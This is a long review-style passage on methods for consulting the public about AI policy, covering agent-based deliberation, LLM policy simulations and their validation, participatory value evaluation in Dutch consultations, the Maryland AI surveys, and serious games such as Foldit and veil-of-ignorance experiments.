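An agent has to guess less if a real person tells it what to say. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested agents that each interview a person and then represent that person in a discussion with other agents. Another agent drafts the policy and revises it after each round of discussion. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, see this as a way to include people in more decisions than they have time for.

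The researchers first ran 1,000 deliberations on how to govern large groups of AI agents, with simulated people as the clients. These produced some interesting proposals, such as protecting agents that report other agents' misconduct, but every deliberation ended at the earliest possible round because everyone was already satisfied. The researchers therefore switched to a task with unavoidable conflict, in which the group divides a budget among four priorities. When the topic is AI and privacy, the priorities include consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance.

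A budget also makes influence measurable. Suppose a client wants to divide the money among four priorities at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the group settles on 25 percent for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that, 20 percent, is the share of the money that would have to move to make the two budgets match, so the similarity score is 100 − 20 = 80.

In 5,947 such deliberations, again with simulated clients, the final budget was closer to a client's wishes if the client had told the agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its preferences as numbers. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did agents that ran on Claude-Opus-5. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Speaking order and the choice of language model have no bearing on which budget is best, so the process fails the test that irrelevant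 design changes should not affect the result. People who know how to instruct an agent would also have an advantage over people who do not.

The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, each of whom tried three processes in random order. In one, the participant joined four AI agents in a discussion. In another, an agent represented the participant. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single system.

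Anthis and colleagues report that representation recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the result of a questionnaire that participants completed after each process. The figure was about 58% when participants compared the three processes directly, and about 40% for ratings given during the discussions. Direct participation also meant talking to machines, so the experiment does not compare representation with a discussion among people. Participants were evenly split when the researchers asked about that comparison.

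Satisfaction is not one of the five tests of a better judgment, and people can be satisfied with a process without learning anything from it. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part directly and 13.9 after being represented. Without a measure of what they learned, it is unclear whether the new budgets were better informed. None of the three processes showed participants the aggregate consequences of a budget.

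### A search through two billion policies

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) combines people's ratings with a language model's estimates to look for ways to reduce three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. In an earlier study, members of the public had proposed actions such as "News publishers should be transparent about any use of AI in stories." The 31 proposals on political manipulation make 2^31 possible policies, or just over two billion, because a policy can include or omit each proposal.

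The researchers score a policy as follows:

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public rating

The Greek letters are weights that the user chooses. To estimate harm reduction, a language model rewrites three short stories about the harm, set about five years in the future, as if the policy were in force. Another model rates how severe and how widespread the harm is in each version, and the drop in these ratings is the harm reduction. Cost is the sum of experts' ratings for each action, and the public rating is an average of how strongly people agreed with the actions and how urgent they found them. The researchers put all the components on a common scale before combining them.

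Nobody could rewrite stories for all two billion policies, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It starts with about 200 random policies, scores them, and combines parts of the better ones into new policies, with an occasional random change. It repeats this until the scores stop improving. This produces a good policy but not necessarily the best one, and repeated runs often produced different policies.

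The weights made a large difference. When only harm reduction counted, the search chose 11 actions on average, and rated severity fell by 1.76 points on a five-point scale. With equal weights, it usually chose one action, and severity fell by 1.28. This is partly because the formula favors short lists. Every added action raises the total cost but can't lift the average public rating above that of the most popular action. A user who saw only the winning policy might conclude that one action is nearly as good as eleven.

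To check the rating model, Barnett and colleagues had 109 Americans rate 18 stories. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for how widespread the harm was, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is fairly good evidence that the model can predict how bad a story will sound to people on average. The ratings don't show whether the policy would work, because a language model also wrote the ending, including how well the policy worked. The researchers say that they measure perceived harm. They also served as their own expert panel on costs, and they present the method as a starting point for discussion.

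Unlike most surveys on AI rules, this search lets people see how the answer changes when the public's wishes count for more. Someone could replace the stories' endings with measured effects and keep the rest of the method.

### Checking a forecast for a rule nobody has tried

A simulation of possible rules is harder to check than a weather forecast, which can be compared with the next day's weather. If a company simulates ten rules and adopts one, nobody will ever see what the other nine would have done. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* argues that the usual measures of predictive accuracy fail for this reason, and warns that an unvalidated simulation is little better than a "Magic 8 Ball". *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites a review in which 15 of 35 studies of language-model agents relied only on subjective validation. In practice, this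 means that somebody found the agents' behavior believable, a test the Shin-Kori agents would probably have passed.

One reply is to test the agents on a past policy whose results are known. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, did this for the United Arab Emirates during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ten agents received profiles, a date and a measure of how strict the restrictions were, and estimated how likely they were to go to work, take transit and so on. The researchers averaged these probabilities and converted them into changes in real movement with a formula of this kind:

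predicted change = a × average probability + b

They fitted a and b separately for each activity to the first year's data and tested the result on dates from October 2021 onward. Without this adjustment, the average error was three times as large, so the agents' raw answers were poor estimates of movement.

Koaik and colleagues report that the agents' average error was 20.7% lower than a standard statistical model's. The agents were more accurate for workplaces, shops and parks, and less accurate for groceries, transit and time at home. Their lower average error depends on workplaces, where the statistical model was off by 70 points and the agents by 8. Across the other five activities, the agents' average error was 29 points, compared with 25 for the statistical model. The test covered only ten dates, and the language model may well have learned about the pandemic from its training data.

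A model that has read about an outcome might repeat it instead of predicting it. Jang and colleagues checked for this by replacing the reactors' real name with an invented one. All six models could state the real panel's recommendation when asked directly, but their agents missed it under the real name and got no more than 2 points closer under the invented one. The safest test uses a policy that took effect after the model's training ended. A chatbot company has many such policies because it changes its rules often, and it can count how many users reworded a refused question before and after each change.

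Another approach is to start with scenarios that can be compared with reality and build up from there. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), who worked with a university's emergency team for about 16 months, recommend this in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* One such scenario is an ordinary graduation day, when everyone leaves calmly. Reproducing it accurately makes the simulation more credible, but people may behave quite differently in a panic, and chatbot users may react to a radically new rule in ways that no earlier change revealed.

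Designers can also run the simulation with several language models and several wordings, and report the range of results. The range shows users how much the result depends on choices unrelated to the rule, but it can miss the true value if the models err in the same direction. In the Shin-Kori test, the six debates ended with between 31% and 49% in favor of resuming construction, all below the real figure of 59%.

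A better range would be based on the size of past errors. The results of the six debates differed from the panel's final answer by 10 to 29 points. If a company found similar errors in its own tests, and its agents predicted 45% support for a new rule, an honest display would show a range of 16% to 74%.

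## Policy simulators that make people choose within limits

When simulations of the public put support anywhere from 16% to 74%, a company still has to ask real people. If it asks about one safeguard at a time, most people may favor every one, because the questions don't show what they would have to give up. Public budget simulators present people with a limited sum of money, or some other scarce resource, and a list of things to spend it on. Dutch researchers have turned this idea into a method for large consultations, called participatory value evaluation (PVE).

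### What participants see

*An introduction to Participatory Value Evaluation* (Mouter, Koster and Dekker, 2019) presents PVE as an alternative to cost-benefit analysis. In a cost-benefit analysis, economists convert each effect of a project into money, based on what people are willing to pay for it as consumers. But people may want something else as citizens. For example, Californians voted overwhelmingly against battery-produced eggs when these were the most popular eggs in the state. Willingness to pay also gives more weight to people with more money, while PVE counts everyone equally.

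*Contrasting the recommendations of participatory value evaluation and cost-benefit analysis* (Mouter, Koster and Dekker, 2021) describes a consultation that used this method for the Amsterdam region's transport authority. Participants had a budget of €100 million and a list of 16 projects that would together cost about €386 million. They could sort and compare the projects by effects such as travel time saved or traffic deaths prevented, and click for more information. They then chose which projects to recommend, and any money left over went into the next year's budget. Afterward they explained in writing why they had chosen each project.

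Participants could also choose nothing or delegate the decision to an expert. A second version had a flexible budget, which they could raise or lower by changing taxes. *Including young people, cutting time and producing useful outcomes* (Mouter, Shortall and colleagues, 2021) reports that people generally spend 20 to 30 minutes on a PVE.

### Four safeguards and two limits

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that wrongly refuses 40,000 harmless questions a year. It is considering four safeguards, and it can spend at most $10 million a year and add at most two seconds to each answer. All figures in this example are invented.

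| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Added delay | Harmful answers prevented | Effect on wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter | $2 million | 1 second | 400 | 50,000 more |
| Second AI model that checks answers | $5 million | 2 seconds | 600 | 10,000 more |
| Staff who review refusals | $4 million | None | 0 | Cuts the total in half |
| Outside testing before updates | $3 million | None | 200 | No change |

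The company can't have all four, which would cost $14 million and add three seconds. Of the 16 possible combinations, 11 stay within both limits, and three of those leave no room for another safeguard:

- The filter, the staff and the testing prevent 600 harmful answers and leave 45,000 wrongful refusals.
- The second model and the staff also prevent 600, with 25,000 wrongful refusals.
- The second model and the testing prevent 800, with 50,000 wrongful refusals.

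These totals assume that no two safeguards catch the same harmful answer. Choosing the third combination over the second prevents 200 more harmful answers and saves $1 million, but it causes 25,000 more refusals, or 125 for each additional harmful answer prevented. A survey with a separate question about each safeguard would not have shown this trade-off.

The example also shows why the screen should recalculate the totals after every click. Reviewing refusals saves 20,000 questions a year on its own but 45,000 if the company also adopts the stricter filter, so a fixed number beside each option would be wrong for most combinations.

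### From portfolios to values

A list of chosen portfolios does not show how much people value each project. Dekker, Koster and Mouter (2019), in *The economics of participatory value evaluation*, estimate this with a statistical model. When the budget is fixed, their model reduces to:

value of a portfolio = sum of the values of the chosen projects + money saved × value of each euro saved

To value each project, the model adds its general appeal, its displayed effects, each multiplied by a weight, and a random term for differences between people. It then takes the exponential of the sum, so improving an effect multiplies the project's value. In a consultation on flood protection, for example, improving both nature and recreation from "no improvement" to "substantial improvement" made a project 1.77 times as attractive.

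The researchers assume that people choose the portfolio they value most. If a participant leaves money unspent, they infer that each chosen project was worth at least as much to that person as saving its cost, and that each rejected project was worth less. If the participant spends everything, they infer that every chosen project offered more value per euro than every rejected one. Different participants see different costs and effects, and a computer finds the values and weights that make everyone's choices most likely. It can then score every affordable portfolio, including ones nobody chose.

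One of these inferences can fail when the limit is tight. Suppose a participant in the chatbot example values the second model at 17 points, the staff at 12, the testing at 8, the filter at 6 and each million dollars saved at 1. Their best affordable choice is the second model and the staff, which leaves $1 million unspent and gives a total of 30 points. They would also buy the testing if they could, because it is worth 8 points to them and the $3 million it costs is worth only 3. The formula still treats the testing as worth less to them than the money.

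A related difficulty arose in Amsterdam, where many participants chose a road tunnel and a traffic safety program for children, which together used about 90% of the budget. Mouter and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell what these people thought of the other 14 projects.

The model also values each project separately and adds up the values, so it can't represent a preference for one project that depends on choosing another. For example, a participant may want staff to review refusals only because they have chosen the strict filter. They can express this preference by selecting both projects, but the model can't capture it.

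### Floods, roads and a lockdown

In the flood consultation, 2,900 people advised the Dutch government on how to spend €700 million. At each of four places on the river Waal, they chose between strengthening the dikes and a more expensive project that also gave the river more room. Both options offered the same protection from floods, but the second also improved nature and recreation. At each place, 60% to 80% of participants chose the second option. According to Mouter and colleagues, people who lived near the river made much the same choices as everyone else.

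The Amsterdam consultation had 2,498 participants, and the researchers evaluated the same 16 projects with both PVE and cost-benefit analysis. The four car projects ranked highest in the cost-benefit analysis, but three of them were among the bottom five in the PVE, where the four safety projects ranked highest.

Much of the difference comes from the value of time. The cost-benefit analysis valued time at an official €9 per hour, so saving a million minutes of travel each working day was worth €36 million a year, nearly 14 times the €2.6 million assigned to preventing one death. In the PVE, preventing one death a year was worth more than saving those million minutes a day. The two methods gave deaths a similar weight relative to injuries, with one death counting as much as 8.3 severe injuries in the PVE and 8.7 in the cost-benefit analysis.

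However, the PVE's ranking is uncertain. In the model, the top project had only a 56% chance of being better than saving the money, and most of the others were also close to 50%. The difference between the two methods' rankings doesn't show which method is right, and Mouter and colleagues take no position on that. The comparison also can't show whether PVE produces better judgments than a vignette survey, because a cost-benefit analysis doesn't ask anyone for an opinion on the projects.

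Participants' written reasons include considerations that are missing from both sets of numbers. Some participants wanted to spread the money fairly across the region, which a person can do only when choosing several projects at once. Others may have put their own interests first. In Purmerend, a town north of Amsterdam, 28% of participants selected only projects in their own area. In southeast Amsterdam, 8% did so, and 37% chose no projects in their own area.

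The method can also reach far more people than a workshop. About 30,000 took part in a PVE on relaxing the Dutch Covid-19 lockdown. In Utrecht, where the city used a PVE to plan how homes would stop heating with natural gas, Mouter and colleagues assessed the consultation against goals set by officials, politicians and residents. It fully met three goals by reaching people who rarely participate, especially the young, taking little of the officials' time and producing useful advice. It only partly met the other two, which were to raise awareness of the decisions ahead and to be meaningful for residents. Raising awareness is the goal closest to being informed, the first test of a better judgment.

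### Do participants use the numbers?

A PVE shows people aggregate consequences, but their choices often do not depend on how large those consequences are. In the flood consultation, only two of the eight displayed effects, nature and recreation, clearly influenced choices in the expected direction. Four had no significant influence, including the number of injuries and floods prevented. The other two influenced choices in the unexpected direction. For example, projects seemed more attractive when more households had to move. Dekker and colleagues dropped both from the model. In Amsterdam, deaths and severe injuries affected choices, but the amounts of travel time, noise and tree cutting had no significant effect.

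Participants may still have considered the numbers. Each person chose only one portfolio, and the numbers varied within limited ranges, so the model could easily have missed a modest influence. People may also care more about whether something happens at all than about how often it happens. Many participants wrote that they had rejected the more expensive project at Oosterhout, one of the four places on the Waal, because households would have to move. They apparently cared less about the number of households than about anyone losing their home. Similarly, a participant in a simulation of an AI rule might object to any wrongful refusals and give the same answer whether the screen shows 5,000 or 50,000.

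Better presentation may not change this. In *Meeting the demand for information provision by participants in Participatory Value Evaluation*, Nouws varied the text of a PVE about storing rainwater in a Rotterdam neighborhood. One version added technical figures and the wider debate on climate change, while the other used plainer language, maps and pictures. Neither version affected people's choices or how empowered they felt. This fits the test that irrelevant design changes should not matter, but the result would be the same if people barely read the text. Participants also differed widely in how much information they wanted, so Nouws suggests letting them open further details as needed.

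Nouws also cites earlier findings that PVE participants often rely on information the tool did not give them, and that people who know little about a subject are easier to influence through framing. Ordinary choice surveys have a similar problem. *Differential attention to attributes in stated preference research* notes that respondents may skip some attributes, and that correcting for this often changes the results considerably. The right correction depends on whether they skipped an attribute to save effort or because they had good reason to think it wouldn't affect their choice.

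Without a quiz after the choice, researchers can't tell whether a participant saw the number of wrongful refusals and accepted it or never looked at it.

### An airport dispute over the limit

Residents, environmental groups and the aviation industry have argued for years about Schiphol, the airport near Amsterdam. In 2022, researchers used a participatory value evaluation (PVE) to ask the public what two new bodies should do, one for public participation and the other for information. The government had too few resources to carry out every proposed task, so participants had to set priorities. *Beyond Face Validity* (de Ruijter, Tuit and Mouter, 2025) describes how the PVE's design became part of the dispute.

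The first version had a slider for each task of the participation body and showed how much of the available resources the choices would use. Some of the people consulted found this limit realistic, but others, especially some residents, found it morally undesirable. So the researchers made a second version, in which participants divided 20 points among the tasks and could spread them evenly. About half the participants received each version.

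The study then measured face validity, which is whether a method seems clear and suitable to the people who use it. Of the 2,466 participants, 1,230 answered these questions, and more than 70% agreed that the PVE was relevant, understandable and complete. The points version, designed to satisfy critics of the limit, did worse than the slider version and was harder to understand. A statistical analysis sorted participants into groups with similar answers. The group that was positive about everything made up 56% of slider users but only about 39% of points users. Another group, which liked the PVE in general but found the task with the sliders or points much less clear, made up 15% of slider users and 39% of points users.

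Face validity is a modest standard, since a clear and pleasant tool can still mislead its users. Mouter also owns stock in Populytics, a company that sells PVEs, and Tuit works there. Evaluations by outsiders are therefore desirable, particularly because Mouter co-wrote most of the studies discussed here. The paper does report criticism from one person involved in the dispute, who said that many participants gave up because the PVE was so long and complicated, and from another, who felt that the fixed list of tasks steered the answers.

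### The Maryland surveys on AI

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has used what it calls a "policymaking simulation" to ask Americans about AI regulation. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,610 registered voters. Participants read a briefing, rated how convincing they found arguments for and against each proposal, then made a recommendation. Experts from both sides had checked that the text was accurate and the arguments were strong. In 2025 the program repeated much of the survey with 1,202 adults.

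One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, to pass a government test before anyone may use them. In 2024, 81% favored it. The other results were similar:

| Proposal | In favor, 2024 | In favor, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | 81% | 79% |
| Government audits of programs already in use | 77% | 78% |
| Disclosure of training data to the government | 72% | 74% |
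| Labels on deepfakes | 83% | 80% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign ads | 84% | 80% |
| Treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 81% | 74% |

The Program for Public Consultation's 2025 questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, showed participants no computed consequences. Before judging the testing proposal, they read five arguments for it and five against. Some mentioned past harm, such as a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. But participants saw no estimate of how many AI programs would fail the test, how long testing would delay the others or what it would cost. They also couldn't change anything and see a different result. The questionnaire is a simulation only in the sense that participants take a policymaker's place.

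The surveys also can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind, because participants in both gave a recommendation only after reading the arguments. Comparing the two years doesn't show this either, since participants read arguments both times and the first sample included only registered voters.

Many people in the surveys found arguments on both sides convincing. In 2025, 83% found the first argument for testing convincing, and 60% found the first argument against it convincing, that such caution would hurt innovation, so at least 43% found both convincing. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), each argument against testing convinced 59% to 69% of people, while each argument for it convinced 77% to 84%.

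The survey did not ask people who accept both arguments how much innovation they would give up for how much safety. It counted someone who would accept a delay of two weeks and someone who would accept two years as both being in favor. Participants could also support all the proposals. A PVE on the same subject could give them a regulator with 200 inspectors and ask how many should test new programs, audit old ones or look for unlabeled deepfakes. Their answers would show which tasks they consider most important, which can't be learned from the survey's six majorities of 74% to 80%.

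That would require someone to estimate what 200 inspectors can accomplish. The Maryland surveys avoid such guesses, and they allow participants to hear the strongest objections, which a table of effects may leave out. The two methods would combine well, with the arguments first and the limited choice afterward. (Discussion among participants, which neither method includes, is a separate matter.)

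### What a limit reveals and what it excludes

A limit makes people show what they would give up. In the flood consultation, most participants gave up the highway expansion and paid extra for nature along the river. If the researchers had asked about each project separately, many might have supported the expansion too.

Limits in a simulator are most useful when they reflect real constraints. A chatbot's reviewers can work only so many hours, and each check adds some delay, so a participant who demands everything doesn't help the company decide. But the company chooses some limits itself. A company that budgets $10 million for safeguards might be able to afford $50 million. A participant could reasonably think it should spend more, but a simulator with a fixed budget can't record that opinion.

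The flexible budget is meant to solve this. In the flood consultation, people with a flexible budget selected each project about as often as those with a fixed one. The rates differed by less than 7 percentage points, so the fixed limit seems to have distorted people's choices little. Their views on the limit were harder to interpret. The model implied that households would want to give up nearly all their private spending to enlarge the public budget, because one extra euro from each of eight million households adds €8 million. Dekker and colleagues did not treat this as a serious recommendation. Participants had recommended an average budget of about €688 million, slightly less than the original €700 million. When a model's results differ this much from what participants chose, a designer should report the participants' choices.

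Some people object to an option on principle. In the chatbot example, a participant might believe that the company must never let an AI model make the final decision on a refusal, whatever human review costs. Another might oppose the stricter filter even if it were free. In a PVE, leaving out the filter looks the same whether the participant opposed it, didn't care about it or ran out of money. The written reasons don't help much to distinguish these cases, because the Amsterdam consultation asked people to explain only the projects they selected.

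It is equally unclear what people mean when they choose nothing, as 2% of participants did in Amsterdam. They may have disliked all 16 projects, wanted to save the money or rejected the whole exercise. People could also delegate the choice, and 15% to 20% did so in the two large consultations. But the survey company paid them less if they delegated (6 tokens instead of 17 in the flood consultation), so the share who would rather not choose is probably higher.

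Finally, the list may not include the option someone wants. A participant in an earlier PVE complained that preselecting the options "steers my choices too much". In the Frisian municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, 45 residents helped develop the options for a PVE on energy and turned the results into recommendations, which the municipality adopted unanimously. Involving people in developing the options works best when they broadly share a goal, as they did in Súdwest-Fryslân. People did not share a goal at Schiphol, and consulting everyone made the PVE longer and more confusing.

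A few follow-up questions can fix most of these problems. After participants submit a portfolio, the tool can ask, for each option they left out, whether they would add it if the limit were higher, whether they would oppose it even if it were free, and whether they think the company owes it to people regardless of cost. It can also ask once whether the limit itself is acceptable. Researchers could then report the priorities of people who accept the limit separately from the objections of those who don't, instead of treating a refusal to make trade-offs as a sign that someone places little value on an option.

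## What players' choices in games can and cannot tell us

A policy simulator gives participants options and a limit. A serious game adds a role, a goal, a score and usually other players, and each of these gives people a reason to choose something they don't believe in. In World Climate, for example, players negotiate as delegates of different countries while a simulator computes the warming that would result from their pledges. A player who represents an oil exporter and offers almost no emissions cuts may be playing the role well, and may privately want deep cuts.

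Researchers who use a game to learn what the public thinks of an AI rule can see which rule a player chose, but not why. The player may think the rule is right, or may have chosen it because it earned the most points. Players' moves have nevertheless produced solid results in biology.

### Games whose answers an experiment can check

The best-known case is Foldit, which *Ten simple rules to create a serious game* describes as an online 3D jigsaw puzzle. Since 2008, players have shaken and wiggled on-screen models of proteins to find their most stable shapes. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker traces the idea to volunteers who lent their home computers to a protein-folding program. They watched its progress on a screen saver and wrote in to say they could do better.

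Players have done at least as well as specialists on some scientific tasks. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a contest in which trained crystallographers, undergraduates, players of the game Foldit and automatic algorithms built models of the same protein from experimental data. Once the researchers set aside the protein's disordered parts, a team of players had the most accurate structure. The contest predates today's AI tools for predicting protein shapes, so players might not win now. In *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists*, players finished four structures in less than 48 hours each, a job that can take specialists much longer by hand.

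Eterna is a similar game about RNA, a molecule built from four chemical letters. Players start with a target shape and a string of one repeated letter, and change letters until the string is predicted to fold into that shape (Rowles, 2013, *Power to the people*). A laboratory can then make the molecule and test whether it does.

The results of a more recent Foldit project depended heavily on such a check. For *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025) gave players 58 poor-quality published protein structures. Players submitted about 80,000 solutions per puzzle. For each protein, the researchers refined the best-scoring solutions by computer and kept the one that best matched experimental data held back for testing. In 43 of the 58, starting from the players' version gave a better overall structure than starting from the published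 one.

The improvement was mostly in geometry, such as fewer overlapping atoms. The fit to the held-back data showed no clear trend. It changed significantly in eight cases, improving in four and worsening in four. Foldit's score counts both geometry and fit to the data, but according to Petrides and colleagues it strongly promotes geometry, which is what the players mostly improved. The researchers could see this because they had a measure outside the game. They now keep the original structure when it fits the data clearly better than the players' version.

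Foldit also needs only one good answer for each protein. One player, Galaxie, produced the winning solution for ten of the 58 proteins, and it made no difference that tens of thousands of other solutions were worse or that the players were unusually keen on puzzles. A consultation on a rule has to count everyone's opinion, and no held-back data would identify the best one. No experiment can show whether stopping one more malicious request justifies blocking 1,333 harmless ones.

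Parts of the problem have checkable answers, though. A company could ask players to write instructions for a filter and test each version on requests that people have already labeled. If one version catches as many malicious requests as another and blocks fewer harmless ones, it is better by almost anyone's standards. Players could find better rules this way, but the public would still have to choose among them.

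### Games about AI policy

Most games about AI policy are for teaching. In *Regulating AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), high school and college students act as members of the US National Security Council. They advise the president on whether to pursue an international agreement on AI, regulate it at the federal level or limit regulation. Students read the case for and against each option but don't see computed consequences. CFR presents the exercise as classroom material, without reporting results.

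Several browser games deal with content moderation, which resembles the chatbot problem because one set of rules covers millions of posts. In Techdirt's *Moderator Mayhem*, the player is a front-line moderator at a growing review site. In its *Trust & Safety Tycoon*, the player heads the safety team, writing rules and allocating resources. Researchers at the University of Helsinki made a comparable game, *Infodemic Inc*. A month after *Moderator Mayhem* came out, Techdirt (2023) called the response great, but popularity doesn't measure what players learned. One of Techdirt's partners, Engine, represents startups and wants policymakers to see how hard it is to run one. A game that makes moderation feel nearly impossible would suit that purpose, whether or not the difficulty is realistic.

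*Content-Moderation-by-Design*, a game from the University of Maryland's EViD Lab, has a more useful structure for studying rules. Players write the moderation policy for an invented platform, then act as moderators and apply it to cases. They quickly find out whether anyone can follow what they wrote. The lab ran trials from May 2020 to June 2021, but it used them to design the game, not to compare players' judgments with those of people who hadn't played.

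*Intelligence Rising*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is a more elaborate role-play about the development of advanced AI, meant to let decision-makers test their assumptions. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns that facilitators saw recur over four years and 43 games. The evidence consists of the facilitators' reflections, and an evaluation by participants was still to come.

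Suppose players in a game like this kept deploying AI systems they considered unsafe. Real companies might do the same, but the game would be weak evidence of that, because the players would be trying to win a race that ends the same afternoon and puts nobody at risk. Their moves would be even weaker evidence of what they think the rule should be, since someone could deploy an unsafe system to keep up with a rival and still believe the law should forbid it.

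*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) summarizes 26 sessions of RAND games about severe economic disruption from AI, including the measures that participants thought governments would need. These recommendations express participants' judgments more directly than moves in a game do. To learn how the game affected the recommendations, researchers would also need to know what the same or similar people would have recommended without playing.

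The party game in *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) came with a before-and-after test. Ten groups of three answered open questions about how generative AI behaves, seven before playing and seven after. The researchers graded each answer as accurate, flawed or showing no clear understanding. The test provides very small-scale evidence about whether players are informed, but not about which rules they would support.

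### Choosing a principle before learning who benefits

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people for five studies in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, the most thorough evaluation of a game about an AI rule. The title refers to the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will have in it.

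Each participant harvested trees in a group of four. Some fields had many trees and others few, and participants expected a bonus for every tree they harvested. The other three members were computer bots, which participants learned in advance in only one of the studies. An AI assistant would either collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping on the rich fields, or help the players who were worst off. Some participants, chosen at random, picked between these two principles before learning which field they had, and the rest picked afterward.

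People who didn't know their field were more likely to choose help for the worst-off than people who did. In the second study, with 890 participants, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 times as high. If half of the informed group had chosen that principle, about 72% of the uninformed group would have. The third study, with 891 participants, replaced the written task with a game in which people steered a figure around a field for a minute. The odds were 2.2 times as high, which corresponds to about 69% on the same assumption.

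The game thus added little to the written version, which took 11 minutes instead of the game's 21. This isn't surprising, since participants in both versions chose the principle before the main round. By then, they had at most practiced the controls and watched videos of the assistant. The comparison doesn't show whether playing under a rule for an hour would change anyone's mind about it.

After the round, Weidinger and colleagues assigned each person a new field and asked which principle they would choose next time. In the second study, some participants had benefited from choosing to help the worst-off but would now lose by it. Of these, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known. Part of this gap probably comes from who was in each group, since players who knew their field was poor might have chosen the principle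 only to get help, and would then have had no reason to keep it once their field was rich. Among participants who had chosen to maximize the harvest and would now lose by it, only 29% of those who had not known their field and 33% of those who had known repeated their choice.

In the fifth study, participants saw bar charts of the outcomes, but the principles were labeled only "Principle A" and "Principle B". Not knowing one's field no longer had a significant effect. With 235 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result still suggests that designers should state a rule in words beside its totals.

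### What the score rewards

A game's score reflects how its designer weighs different errors. In the calculator example, the lenient chatbot filter misses 40 malicious requests and blocks 9,999 harmless ones, while the strict filter misses 10 and blocks 49,995. Suppose a game deducts one point for each harmless request blocked and 1,000 points for each malicious one missed. The lenient filter loses 49,999 points and the strict one 59,995, so anyone who wants to win will choose the lenient one. If the penalty for a miss is 2,000 points, the totals are 89,999 and 69,995, and the same player will choose the strict one. Because the designer's penalty determines which filter this player chooses, a researcher would be wrong to report either choice as public opinion.

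Players can notice that a game's goals influence their choices. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences interviewed people who had taken part in a megagame, a very large game in which many teams pursue opposing goals at once. One participant suggested that it is easy to let your morals slide when there are material goals to achieve.

Researchers can address this by asking players for their judgment after the game, when it no longer affects the score. They might ask which filter a real company should use and state clearly that the answer earns no points. This may not be enough, because an hour of losing points for missed requests could make those requests seem more important. To check, researchers can randomly give half of the players the 1,000-point penalty and half the 2,000-point one. If the two groups still disagree after play, the score has changed their judgment. Researchers could also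 let players set the penalty themselves, since the aim is to learn how many blocked users they think one missed request is worth. Designers also can't assume that what people learn in a game will stay with them outside it. The review *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026) describes the evidence on skill transfer as inconsistent.

Some moves are experiments rather than attempts to win. Villareale, Fox and Zhu (2024), in *Can Games Be AI Explanations?*, point out that simulation games teach their rules through trial and error. In *Farming Simulator 19*, for instance, players gradually discover which crops suit which season. A player may plant in the wrong month to see what happens, and a player of a moderation game may ban everybody for the same reason. Experimenting is a good way to learn how a system works, so designers shouldn't discourage it. They can instead leave the early rounds out of the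 opinion data, let people restart as often as they like and, at the end, ask them to submit the one rule they endorse.

### Roles, volunteers and people who quit

Players who are assigned a role may act on that role's reasons instead of their own. A student who represents the Pentagon in the Council on Foreign Relations exercise, for example, may argue against regulation because the role seems to require it. Roles can also narrow a player's attention, as in the Estonian welfare game, where the students who played clients came to talk mostly about their own profiles. But players don't always portray their roles well, which was a weakness of *Intelligence Rising* too, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. A move may then reflect neither the player's own opinion nor what a real official would do.

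Researchers can assign roles at random, ask all players the same question out of character afterward, and compare the answers by role. If those who played moderators want a much stricter rule than those who played users, their roles probably influenced their answers. Having players switch roles halfway, as in the Maryland game, should reduce the difference.

Designers can also ask players for their judgment before assigning roles. This has worked when participants had a real conflict of interest. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias in resource allocation during the COVID-19 crisis* (2021) reports two preregistered studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, on who should receive scarce medical resources. Older participants opposed favoring the young, but supported it when they reasoned as if they didn't know who they would be. Whether this is an improvement depends partly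 on one's ethics. Someone might think that older people were right to object and that the exercise led them to give up a legitimate claim. It would be safer to collect and report both answers.

The people who play may also differ from the general public. Pérez, Castro and López (2023) observe in *Serious Games and AI* that, with few exceptions, academic experiments with serious games have small and biased samples. The exception they cite is the Moral Machine, whose sample was enormous but still consisted of volunteers. People who seek out a game about AI safety presumably worry about AI more than most, or enjoy games more, and weighting the results by age and education won't correct for either. A better approach is to draw a random sample of the public, pay people to play, and publish the results of the open version separately.

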